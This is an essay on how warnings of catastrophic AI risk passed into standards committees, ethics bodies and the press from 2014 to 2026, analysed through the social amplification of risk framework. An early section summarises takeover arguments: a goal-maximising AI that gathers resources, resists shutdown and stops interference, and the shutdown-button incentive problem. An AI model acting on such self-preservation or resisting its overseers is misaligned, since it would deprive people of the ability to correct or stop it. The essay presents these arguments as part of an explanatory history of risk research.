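# How claims of catastrophic AI risk entered engineering bodies, ethics initiatives and standards committees, 2014–2026

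## The claims, the institutions and how a standard is written

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote of machines dominating humanity, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener returned to the subject in the mid-twentieth century (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). From 2014 on, warnings by well-known people brought the idea to a mass audience, and it began to appear in the work of engineering societies, expert panels on ethics and technical standards committees. Those bodies kept some of the warning, reworded some and left some out. Risk researchers explain such changes with the social amplification of risk framework of 1988, in which people and institutions strengthen or weaken a message about a danger as they pass it on. The framework does not address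 whether the message is true.

### What the warnings claim

Existential risk is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, in which humanity goes extinct or suffers a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would probably recover. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the term famous with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, deliberately left open how anyone would build it.

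The best-known warning is about a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the first step of the argument to the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in the 1960s. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom added that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system skilled at planning need not have decent goals. The researcher Steve Omohundro had already argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to that goal. On this reasoning, a superintelligence could be deadly without malice. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as it can turns the planet into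 a factory and stops anyone who interferes, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

Bostrom argued that a limited order would not remove the problem. A machine told to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to go on counting with ever more hardware. Nate Soares and colleagues asked what value a designer should have the system place on being switched off. If the value is too low, the system resists, and if it is too high, the system has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If the designer makes the system exactly indifferent, it has a reason to gamble wildly and force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly.

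The argument depends on the assumption that the system is a maximiser, always choosing whatever yields the most of some quantity. Burden et al. point out that humans do not obviously behave that way, and they leave open whether a generally intelligent machine would. This seems the right assumption to question, because the argument is strong for maximisers but does not establish whether engineers will build them.

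Deliberate misuse is a simpler worry. A user sets out to cause mass harm, say by designing a pathogen or crippling a power grid, and the AI helps as intended. This requires neither superintelligence nor an AI that pursues the wrong goal. Kasirzadeh lists cyberattacks, armed drones and automated social engineering under malicious use, and counts them among AI's "social" risks, which most writers separate from existential ones. Misuse would become a catastrophic risk if AI let a small group do damage that used to take a state.

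In a third version of the warning, people lose control gradually, without a dramatic takeover. They hand decisions to machines until they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the systems they depend on. Kasirzadeh describes a broader gradual path, which she calls accumulative, where manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption wear down institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, by contrast treats catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

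The accumulative view matters to this institutional history because it joins two camps that have often kept apart. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an interviewer that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. If Kasirzadeh is right, a committee drafting rules on disinformation may be working on existential risk without using the phrase. But her view also makes nearly every AI harm a contribution to collapse, so hardly any document could count as having ignored the danger. To trace what happened to the warnings, it is safer to rely on the risks a text names.

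### Three kinds of institution

Professional societies represent the people in an occupation. The largest covered here is the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers). The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT in Britain, serve computing. All three run journals and conferences, issue policy statements and maintain codes of conduct, which bind only their own members.

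Ethics initiatives are groups of experts who publish principles. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, for example, had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It published ethics guidelines in 2019 and finished its work in 2020.

Standards bodies write documents that let people who don't know each other build, buy and inspect things on the same terms. ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies, work on AI through a joint committee, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary AI frameworks. It consults the public on drafts but does not put them to a member vote.

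The IEEE is a society of engineers, it sponsored the ethics guideline *Ethically Aligned Design*, and its Standards Association (IEEE SA) writes standards. "The IEEE has warned" can therefore mean several things. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, participants may not imply, without permission, that they speak for the IEEE. A standards committee that makes a public statement must say that the views are its own, and if the statement addresses safety, IEEE lawyers must first approve it in writing.

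### From proposal to publication

AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* reduces the various bodies' procedures to six stages: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and later review. The details differ between bodies and determine who can change a standard's wording and when.

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the joint rulebook of the two bodies, set out the international procedure. A national standards body, or one of a few other entitled parties, proposes a new document. The committee's active member countries then vote, normally over twelve weeks. The proposal needs two-thirds of their votes, and at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts. Those experts form or join a working group and write a draft, which usually goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment.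 New drafts follow until the chair judges that the members agree.

Every national body, including those that took no part in the committee, then has twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, a six-week final vote follows with the same thresholds. A project that has not reached that last stage after 36 months lapses unless it gets an extension of up to a year.

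Under ISO's rules, a country's vote against a draft counts only if technical comments come with it, so general unease about where AI is heading does not affect the result until somebody turns it into a proposed change. Nobody can make technical changes at the final vote, and comments submitted then are marked "noted for future consideration". The serious arguments over wording happen earlier, largely over drafts that circulate inside the committee. The public's best chance to influence the text is the enquiry stage, when ISO says national members should show it to the widest possible range of people at home.

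An IEEE SA project begins with a formal request for authorisation, and its meetings must be open. IEEE SA's ballots differ from ISO's. Interested people who pay the fee join a balloting group and classify themselves as, for instance, producers or users, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days, and passing requires a 75 percent return rate and 75 percent approval. The group handling comments must mark each one as accepted, revised or rejected, and give its reasons unless it accepts the comment word for word. Once a draft has 75 percent approval, later comments may address only changed passages, text affected by the changes and unresolved objections.

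According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every harmonised standard (one that supports an EU law) begins with a request from the Commission, whose officials then attend the committee's meetings but don't draft the standard. CEN and CENELEC normally hold an enquiry and then a formal vote. For AI standards, they skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive and hold comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The two bodies describe the measure as exceptional and temporary. While it is in force, the first edition of a standard can be published without addressing a sound objection raised at the enquiry.

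### Who takes part, and what counts as agreement

Experts in working groups draft ISO/IEC standards, and countries vote on them. The experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the country that sent them. A multinational non-profit organisation with relevant expertise can also apply to join a working group as a "liaison". Its representative may contribute to the draft but has no vote and may not lead the project. People who want to join the European AI committee, JTC 21, apply through their national standards body. Some IEEE projects admit organisations instead of individuals, and IEEE SA opens that kind of membership to corporations, government agencies, universities and non-profits. These rules are fairly open, but in practice they favour people whose employers will pay for years of meetings.

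ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, together with an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection comes from an important enough group, and if it does, they must only try in good faith to resolve it. Someone who believes a draft ignores catastrophic risk, or who considers such risk unrealistic, can have the objection recorded in the minutes and can appeal, but cannot veto the draft.

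Whatever the members agree on must also fit the form of a standard. In standards, "shall" usually marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and ISO and IEC's drafting rules allow only requirements that someone can verify. This lets a supplier know when it has done what is required, and lets an auditor apply the same test to different companies. "The provider shall record who can halt the system, and test the procedure every year" meets the rule, but "The system shall never escape human control" does not, because no inspection could establish it.

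The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, though not a standard, includes requirements written so that they can be checked. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code's eighth commitment requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for large-scale risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An inspector can ask who holds each one. The commitment also calls for a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to check.

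Still, the process of writing a standard consistently pushes committees towards procedures and away from predictions. Any danger that is hard to measure would have had trouble getting into the text, so a missing phrase is weak evidence of what committee members believed.

### How much force each document has

The documents in this history differ greatly in what they can make anyone do. From weakest to strongest:

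| Document | What it can demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Nothing; it appeals to readers | The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction |
| Ethics guideline | Adherence to principles, with no test of conformity | *Ethically Aligned Design* |
| Technical report | Nothing; it may contain only information | CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024, on conformity assessment |
| Voluntary standard | Checkable requirements, for those who adopt it | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on AI management systems |
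| Code of practice | Commitments that signatories use to show they obey a law | The EU code for general-purpose AI models |
| Harmonised standard | Checkable requirements that bring a legal presumption of compliance | EN 18286:2026, on quality management |

The order is approximate. A technical report is less demanding than a guideline, but it comes from a recognised committee and can become a basis for later requirements. NIST's frameworks fall between guidelines and voluntary standards because they are detailed but have no pass-or-fail test. A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once a large customer writes it into contracts.

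Even a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Commission, public authorities must then prove otherwise. The presumption applies only once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first such standard for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October. An international standard on a related subject, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the law and asked for a new one. A fact sheet from the Luxembourg site Portail Qualité lists a European standard on AI risk management as still in draft.

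The term "high-risk" in the AI Act can cause confusion because it refers to harm to people's health, safety or rights, not to catastrophe. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as typical high-risk uses. The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and companies have the code of practice for those models. The wording of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* would let harmonised standards cover general-purpose models too, but the ones now in preparation are for high-risk systems. The part of European law closest to the original warnings therefore relies, for now, on the code of practice, which is the second-strongest kind of document.

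### The story in dates

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praise it.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, releases an open letter on research priorities for AI.
- December 2016: The IEEE releases the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The first edition follows in March 2019.
- April 2019: The EU's expert group publishes its ethics guidelines.
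- 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act in April, and CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June.
- 2023: NIST issues its AI Risk Management Framework in January, the Center for AI Safety its statement on extinction in May, and ISO and IEC their management standard in December.
- 2024–2025: The EU publishes the AI Act in July 2024 and the code of practice for general-purpose models a year later. After amendments in 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).
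- 2026: Authorities begin enforcing the Act on 2 August, by the account in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). EN 18286 takes legal effect in October. In November the EU's Ombudswoman, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), calls for more openness about how such standards come into being.

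## Social amplification of risk: how the theory works and what it predicts

Some hazards that experts rate as minor cause public alarm and enormous expense, while others that experts rate as serious get little attention. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out a framework for studying both outcomes together. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office paid for part of the work. According to *After amplification* (2003), the questions behind it arose from a dispute over a nuclear waste facility at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and hoped others would build it into a theory.

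Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the size of the harm. By that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people equals the certain death of one person. Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that most people don't judge danger this way, and that bias is only part of the reason. People also care about things the formula leaves out, including whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, who bears it and whether it could be catastrophic.

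### From signal to response

A signal is a message about a risk. It may come from direct experience, such as living through a flood, or from something a person reads or hears. An amplification station is any person or body that receives a signal, changes it and passes it on. The 1988 list of stations includes scientists who assess a risk, institutions that manage it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, networks of friends and colleagues, and public agencies. Professional societies and standards committees also fit the definition.

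The message can have several layers. When a government agency measures the pollution from a factory, the measurement is the factual layer. Someone may then infer that the pollution threatens health, someone else may judge that it exceeds the legal limit, and a campaigner may attach a symbol such as "big business". A station can alter any one of these layers without changing the others.

Kasperson and colleagues hypothesised seven steps between receiving a signal and acting on it. Here is how they might apply to an imaginary engineer on a professional society's ethics committee who receives an open letter about AI:

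1. She filters the signals that reach her, reading this letter and ignoring a dozen others.
2. She decodes it, taking "loss of control" to mean an off switch that fails.
3. She draws inferences, often with mental shortcuts. A robot accident she remembers makes the danger seem likely.
4. She attaches social values, such as an engineer's duty to protect the public, and concludes that the society should act.
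5. She talks to colleagues, who confirm or correct her reading.
6. She forms an intention, in this case to propose a new clause.
7. She and the committee act, by adopting the clause or dropping it.

Nobody has established that people go through exactly these steps. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a review of the field by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), lists only five.

A station can alter a message when it receives it, by noticing some parts and interpreting them, and again when it recodes the message for the next audience. Institutional rules, the station's role and its guess about what the audience wants influence the recoding. A reporter may notice only the worst case in a long study, and then cut the qualifications to fit the page. In a standards committee, recoding may well change the message more than reception does. Members could fully understand a warning about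 loss of control and agree with it, but still send on only a clause about testing the off switch, because a requirement has to be verifiable. The published standard shows only the combined result, so a historian needs drafts, comments and minutes to tell the two changes apart.

A message can also gain force without gaining any facts, whether or not it is true. Kasperson and colleagues argued that a group of Nobel laureates commands attention and belief more easily than a nuclear industry press release, and that a prestigious source can make up for trivial content, at least for a while. An appeal to a cherished value makes people more tolerant of weak evidence. Repetition also helps, especially from different sources. They suspected that adding or deleting symbols is the most powerful change, though they offered no test of this. If they were right, replacing "extinction" with "adverse impact"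 could matter more than cutting a page of evidence.

How people respond to an event depends partly on what they think it means for the future. A train crash that kills many people may disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public thinks it understands trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control.

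Secondary effects are the consequences of that response. They include lost sales, new regulations, changes in training, higher insurance costs and distrust of institutions. People react to these effects, which can start another round of amplification. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French makers at first celebrated. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of who had made it. In the case of AI, a new safety institute or standards project would be a secondary effect of earlier warnings and also a new station, with its own rules for what to pass on.

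### A reactor, a gas and a fumigant

The best-known case of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and led reactors worldwide to operate less. It may even have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Some of the fear came from a report during the accident that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Afterwards, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation, so the response may have added to the physical danger.

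Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in buildings, illustrates attenuation. The hazard was significant and well documented, but the public took little interest in it. Kasperson and colleagues also gave smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples. They considered some attenuation indispensable because people could not cope if they attended to every danger, but it can also delay protective action.

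The case of ethylene dibromide (EDB), a chemical for fumigating soil and grain, is less famous but more useful for a history of committees, because experts narrowed the account of the risk before journalists reported it. In 1984, when Americans were intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated its work on EDB in those two places, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, through the air. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air. An expert committee's account of a danger can't automatically be treated as undistorted, because the committee has already made choices under social pressure.

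The authors chose these cases to illustrate their framework, so the cases can't show how often it holds.

### Passing a message down a chain

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran an experiment on how messages change as people pass them on. They recruited 154 people, averaging about 23 years old, mainly around the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg, and arranged them in 14 chains. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and half with food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in all, that balanced good and bad points. That person wrote a message for the second, who read only the message and wrote a new one for the third, and so on.

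After the fifth person, each chain split in two. In one branch, the sixth person again received only the previous message. In the other, the sixth person also received the original articles, so the experimenters could see whether balanced information would undo the changes. Both branches ended with an eighth person. Coders counted the positive and negative statements in every message and compared each message with the one before to find what was new, distorted or missing. One experimenter coded everything, and five helpers who did not know the study's purpose coded it again. The two sets of counts agreed closely.

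At each handover, a statement about nuclear energy had a 37 percent chance of being lost, and one about additives a 35 percent chance. If the nuclear rate were constant, only about one in six statements from the first message would survive four more handovers. People also distorted more than 40 percent of statements and added many new ones. The share of negative statements grew, averaging 74 percent in the nuclear chains and 65 percent in the additive chains. Participants' worry rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no difference between the topics.

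The sixth person distorted 20 percent of statements when shown the original articles and 61 percent without them. But messages in the nuclear chains were still significantly more negative than at the start, even when the writer had just read the balanced articles. People who knew more about the topic changed their opinions less.

Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity rises faster for dreaded topics, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the additive chains, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two patterns. Several of the tests also treat the messages as independent, although each depends on the one before it, and there were only seven chains per topic. There is stronger evidence that people drop and distort much of what they pass on. In an earlier experiment by Moussaïd and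 colleagues, messages also became shorter and less accurate as they passed along chains of ten people.

The drift towards bad news is not universal. The 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues describes an experiment in which people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and played it down when they passed it on. Standards committees differ even more from the chains of participants, because their members can check the source, argue with one another and demand reasons for a change. They may drop as much information as the participants did and still make the message less alarming.

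### Amplified relative to what?

To say that society has amplified a risk seems to require knowing how big the risk was to begin with. The social scientists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised this problem as soon as the framework appeared. Rayner thought the framework treated the expert view as correct and everything afterwards as distortion. Rip asked whether "amplified" describes a miscalculation or merely expresses the opinion that people are making too much noise.

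Kasperson and colleagues offered a reply in the original article, writing that "there is no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". They considered the public's response part of what determines the size of a risk. But they also opened the article by asking why risks that technical experts consider minor cause such strong reactions, a question that makes sense only if the experts' estimate is the baseline. They therefore relied on a baseline they rejected, and I don't think any later defence has entirely removed this tension.

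The James Hutton Institute's critical essay *It was like the Titanic* adds that calling a risk "amplified" can mean either that it gets more publicity or that it becomes more dangerous. Neglect can make a risk more dangerous, so the risks that get little publicity may be the dangerous ones. The essay also asks how anyone could decide how many tweets about the Zika virus are too many. *Chalara and the Social Amplification of Risk* (Pidgeon and Barnett, 2013), a review for the British government after an outbreak of ash tree disease, gives an example from the mad cow disease crisis. Giving up beef was an easy precaution for most consumers but a disaster for the beef industry, which saw it as an overreaction. The review also reports the view of the researchers Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett that people mostly use "amplification" to label opinions they don't share.

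The objection is especially serious for AI, because experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is even plausible. It is less serious for a comparison of texts. If one draft mentions human extinction and the next mentions "societal harm" instead, the second is weaker, whatever the real danger. "Attenuated" then means weaker than the earlier text and implies nothing about how strong the text should have been.

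### Active audiences and weak predictions

The picture of signals travelling from sender to receiver can make the public look passive. In *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Petts, Horlick-Jones and Murdock analysed newspaper and television coverage from the first half of 1999 and studied how people interpreted it. They found that people combined media reports with personal experience and other knowledge, and called the public "sophisticated users of the media". In their view, the framework raised good research questions but could not fully explain how varied media and their audiences affect each other. This criticism is partly unfair, since the 1988 article treats every recipient as someone who interprets and passes on information. But it does apply to any history in which committees simply receive a warning from the press, because committee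 members have careers, employers and opinions, and some may have helped to write the warning.

A companion study, HSE's *The impact of social amplification of risk on risk communication* (2001), looked for testable hypotheses in the framework but found it too simple to supply them. The study proposed examining "critical points", when the public image of a hazard changes sharply in direction, speed or strength. It presented its additions as giving the framework some predictive power, and perhaps changing it enough to replace it.

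Some evidence suggests that the framework gets the broad pattern right. *The media and genetically modified foods* used surveys from before, during and after a surge of British reporting in spring 1999. People's sense of risk rose and fell as the framework predicts. However, their view of the benefits seemed to fall permanently, and their trust in regulators did not change, although loss of trust is one of the framework's standard secondary effects.

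Defenders of the framework have mostly responded to criticism by claiming less for it. Pidgeon, Kasperson and Slovic collected work from across the field in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (2003). One chapter, *Searching for the public policy relevance of the risk amplification framework* (2003), argues that officials almost never deal with a hazard separately from public concern about it, so a concept that joins the two suits their work. By 2022 Kasperson and colleagues had counted more than 50 further research articles. They said that the framework is not a theory and does not predict social outcomes, but defended it as a way to organise evidence and explore hypotheses. One study in their collection used it to explain why the response to the American opioid crisis was muted before 2011 and alarmed afterwards. The study could not use the framework to judge whether either response was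 appropriate, and found that it takes too little account of economic incentives.

A weakness of the social amplification framework is that it can describe both alarm and silence in hindsight, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Anyone who wants to test it has to predict beforehand which stations will strengthen a message and which will weaken it.

### A hazard without an accident

Most of the classic cases begin with a leak, a contaminated product or some other mishap, but the 1988 article's examples of events with high "signal value" include several that need no accident. Scientists may dispute a study, which suggests that the experts do not understand the hazard. Regulators or company officials may resign on grounds of conscience, which suggests that managers are hiding something. An official assurance that a risk is very low can also backfire if people take it to mean that the officials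 don't care. Pidgeon and Barnett include "hypothesised" accidents among the events that can start the process. Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman later applied the framework to AI.

When people have no direct experience of a hazard, they depend on what others tell them. The framework therefore predicts that concern will follow the amount of information, how dramatic it is, the symbols it uses and the prestige of the speakers, even when the evidence stays the same. Public disagreement between experts should increase concern if people are already afraid. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, adds that distrust of institutions makes amplification more likely, and that events which people dread or understand poorly have a high potential for secondary effects. A warning that AI could end humanity describes an event of this kind.

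AI risk also fits a description of attenuation. In the 2022 collection, Schweizer and colleagues examined dangers that spread through interconnected systems and found that the public generally underrates them, because they seem remote and ambiguous and because people distrust the scientific assessments. The framework as a whole therefore does not predict whether the public will worry about AI.

The theory is more useful for predicting differences between institutions. If an institution's roles and rules determine how it recodes a warning, then a campaign group and a standards committee should each change the same warning in a different but consistent way. The campaign group should keep the vivid language, and the committee should replace it with procedures. The theory also predicts that new institutes and rules will follow peaks of attention, and that some will outlast them. Pidgeon and Barnett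 describe this pattern after the 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York, which killed 146 workers. Public outrage faded, but it had already led to reform of the city's fire and workplace safety rules. They add that such moments tend to produce change when workable proposals already exist, which would favour people who come to a committee with a clause already drafted.

The framework would be less credible if institutions with very different rules made the same changes, or if they revised their texts in response to new technical evidence but not to surges of publicity. Rival theories predict some of the same edits, so finding edits that fit the framework would not show which theory is right.

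### Coding a pair of drafts

Jagiello and Hills compared each message with the one before it, and their method adapts easily to documents. A coder takes each claim in the earlier draft and looks for it in the later one. Suppose the earlier draft contains this invented sentence: "Developers shall plan for an AI system that resists shutdown and causes a catastrophe."

| Code | When it applies | What the later draft might contain |
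|---|---|---|
| Kept | The danger, its scale and the force of the text are the same | The same sentence, with at most a change of style |
| Reworded | The danger is recognisable, but its scale, cause or likelihood differs | "Developers shall plan for an AI system that fails to shut down." |
| Moved | The claim survives in a place with different force or prominence | The same sentence in an annex that contains only information |
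| Removed | No passage states the danger | Nothing on shutdown or catastrophe |

If a committee both rewords and moves a claim, the coder records both changes. The coder should also note whether a change makes the claim stronger or weaker, and list new claims separately, because a committee can add dangers as well as cut them. Ideally, a second person who does not know what the comparison is meant to test codes the same drafts.

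Claims about catastrophe need to be compared with the other claims in the draft. In the chain experiment, more than a third of statements were lost at each handover, on both topics. If a committee shortens a document by cutting a third of all its claims, the loss of a third of its catastrophic claims is ordinary editing. The committee has singled out catastrophic claims only if it removes or weakens them more often than the others. Even then, the codes record what changed but not why. A committee may remove a sentence because members find it implausible, because it falls outside the project's scope or because no auditor could check it, and only the comments and replies can show which.

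## How warnings by famous people reached the public, 2014–2018

The public concern about AI that began in 2014 started with a newspaper article rather than an accident. The British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking* on 1 May, timed to the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. Despite its title, the article had four authors: the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was the only one whose main field was AI.

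Most of the article was balanced. The four wrote that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. They worried about weapons that choose their own targets in the near term and economic upheaval in the medium term. They said that no physical law prevents a machine from out-thinking a human brain, and that in the longer term such a machine might repeatedly improve its own design. They argued that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they'll leave the lights on. They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, but they did not ask for a ban or a law.

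The authors had ties to those institutes. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, 33 people met at Tegmark's home in April 2014 and decided to found one of them, the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark then put the article together and recruited the other three authors. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to another, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The biographical notes under the article gave the authors' academic posts and prizes but not these connections. The first warning therefore came from people who were already organising around the issue and knew that a famous name could draw attention to it, though this doesn't count against their argument.

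Engineers heard about the warning almost at once. *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, in the electronics trade magazine Electronic Design, was more careful than the general press coverage. It named all four authors and kept the condition in their warning that AI might be humanity's last great event "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

### Bostrom, Musk and Hawking

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014. The book makes an argument about machines that pursue the wrong goal, but does not predict that superintelligence is near. Journalists often made this sound more like a film plot. *Slate* ran an excerpt under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". A MetaFilter post, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), lists it among other coverage. International Business Times UK wrote in *Elon Musk* that the book "involves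 a robot uprising".

That December, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another of the four non-profits, tried to correct two misunderstandings of the argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. The first was that the argument assumes advanced AI is coming soon. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected advanced AI later than AI scientists tended to, but thought making it safe would take decades of work. The second was to imagine a machine that "wakes up" and turns on its makers, although the argument doesn't require malice.

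Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought the book to a much larger audience. On 3 August he recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Pasick (2014) reproduced both messages in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that users shared or liked the recommendation thousands of times.

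On 24 October, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium asked Musk about AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported his reply that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". Musk said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quoted him at greater length, including his comparison of AI developers to a man in a story who summons a demon and feels sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had given the warning "in no uncertain terms", although his sentence about the biggest existential threat contained both "guess" and "probably". International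 Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* named two unrelated fears of that autumn in its headline.

Hawking's interview with the BBC followed on 2 December. It touched on the predictive software that helped him communicate after motor neurone disease took his speech, and the interviewer asked how far engineers had come towards creating AI. Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) reported that he called "primitive forms" of AI useful. But he warned that a version able to surpass humans "could spell the end of the human race", because it could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

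| What the speaker said | Headline | What the headline lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four authors, May: AI is "potentially the best or worst thing" to happen to humanity | CNBC, quoted by The Week: "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking" | The benefits, the nearer risks and three of the authors |
| Musk, August: AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Pasick: "Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes" | The subject, since "AI" became "robots" |
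| Musk, October: AI is "probably" the biggest threat, "if I were to guess" | Live Science: "Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'" | The guess, and the call for oversight |
| Hawking, December: AI that surpasses humans "could spell the end of the human race" | Associated Press: "Artificial intelligence could end mankind" | The condition that AI must first surpass humans |

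Two quite different statements by Hawking, seven months apart, ran under almost the same headline. Three of the four headlines kept the word "could", and none invented the danger. The editors mostly cut conditions and benefits, as Kasperson and colleagues would expect of a reporter fitting a long message into a small space. Hawking's December answer had itself left out most of what the May article said about weapons, jobs and the end of poverty.

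The speakers' prestige visibly helped their warnings spread. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* said of Musk that when such a pioneer worries about AI, "the world listens". In The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, the academic David Dowe wrote that the question deserved a quick response because someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised it. Even critics therefore spread the warning by responding to it. An AI researcher began one reply, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, by regretting the need to contradict a "much-loved genius".

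Hawking's later wording was more balanced. At a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2017, he said that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation and that "we just don't know" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*). His starker 2014 remark stayed in circulation longer. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found the *New York Post* running a story on it in May 2023, five years after his death.

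### When Twitter users began to link AI with extinction

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the social amplification framework to this episode. They collected Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and looked for when risk became a significant part of how people represented AI. They also examined which risks people had in mind, how experts addressed lay people and what the secondary effects were.

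After the fourth quarter of 2014, the risk that people associated with AI became mostly existential. Other worries, such as objections to sex robots from some feminist and conservative religious groups, were less prominent. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts taking public positions, rather than actual disasters, had changed the perception of risk. They counted new companies and institutes and a White House policy initiative among the secondary effects. They pointed out that such effects can be good or neutral, which is a useful correction to a literature focused on lost sales and lost trust.

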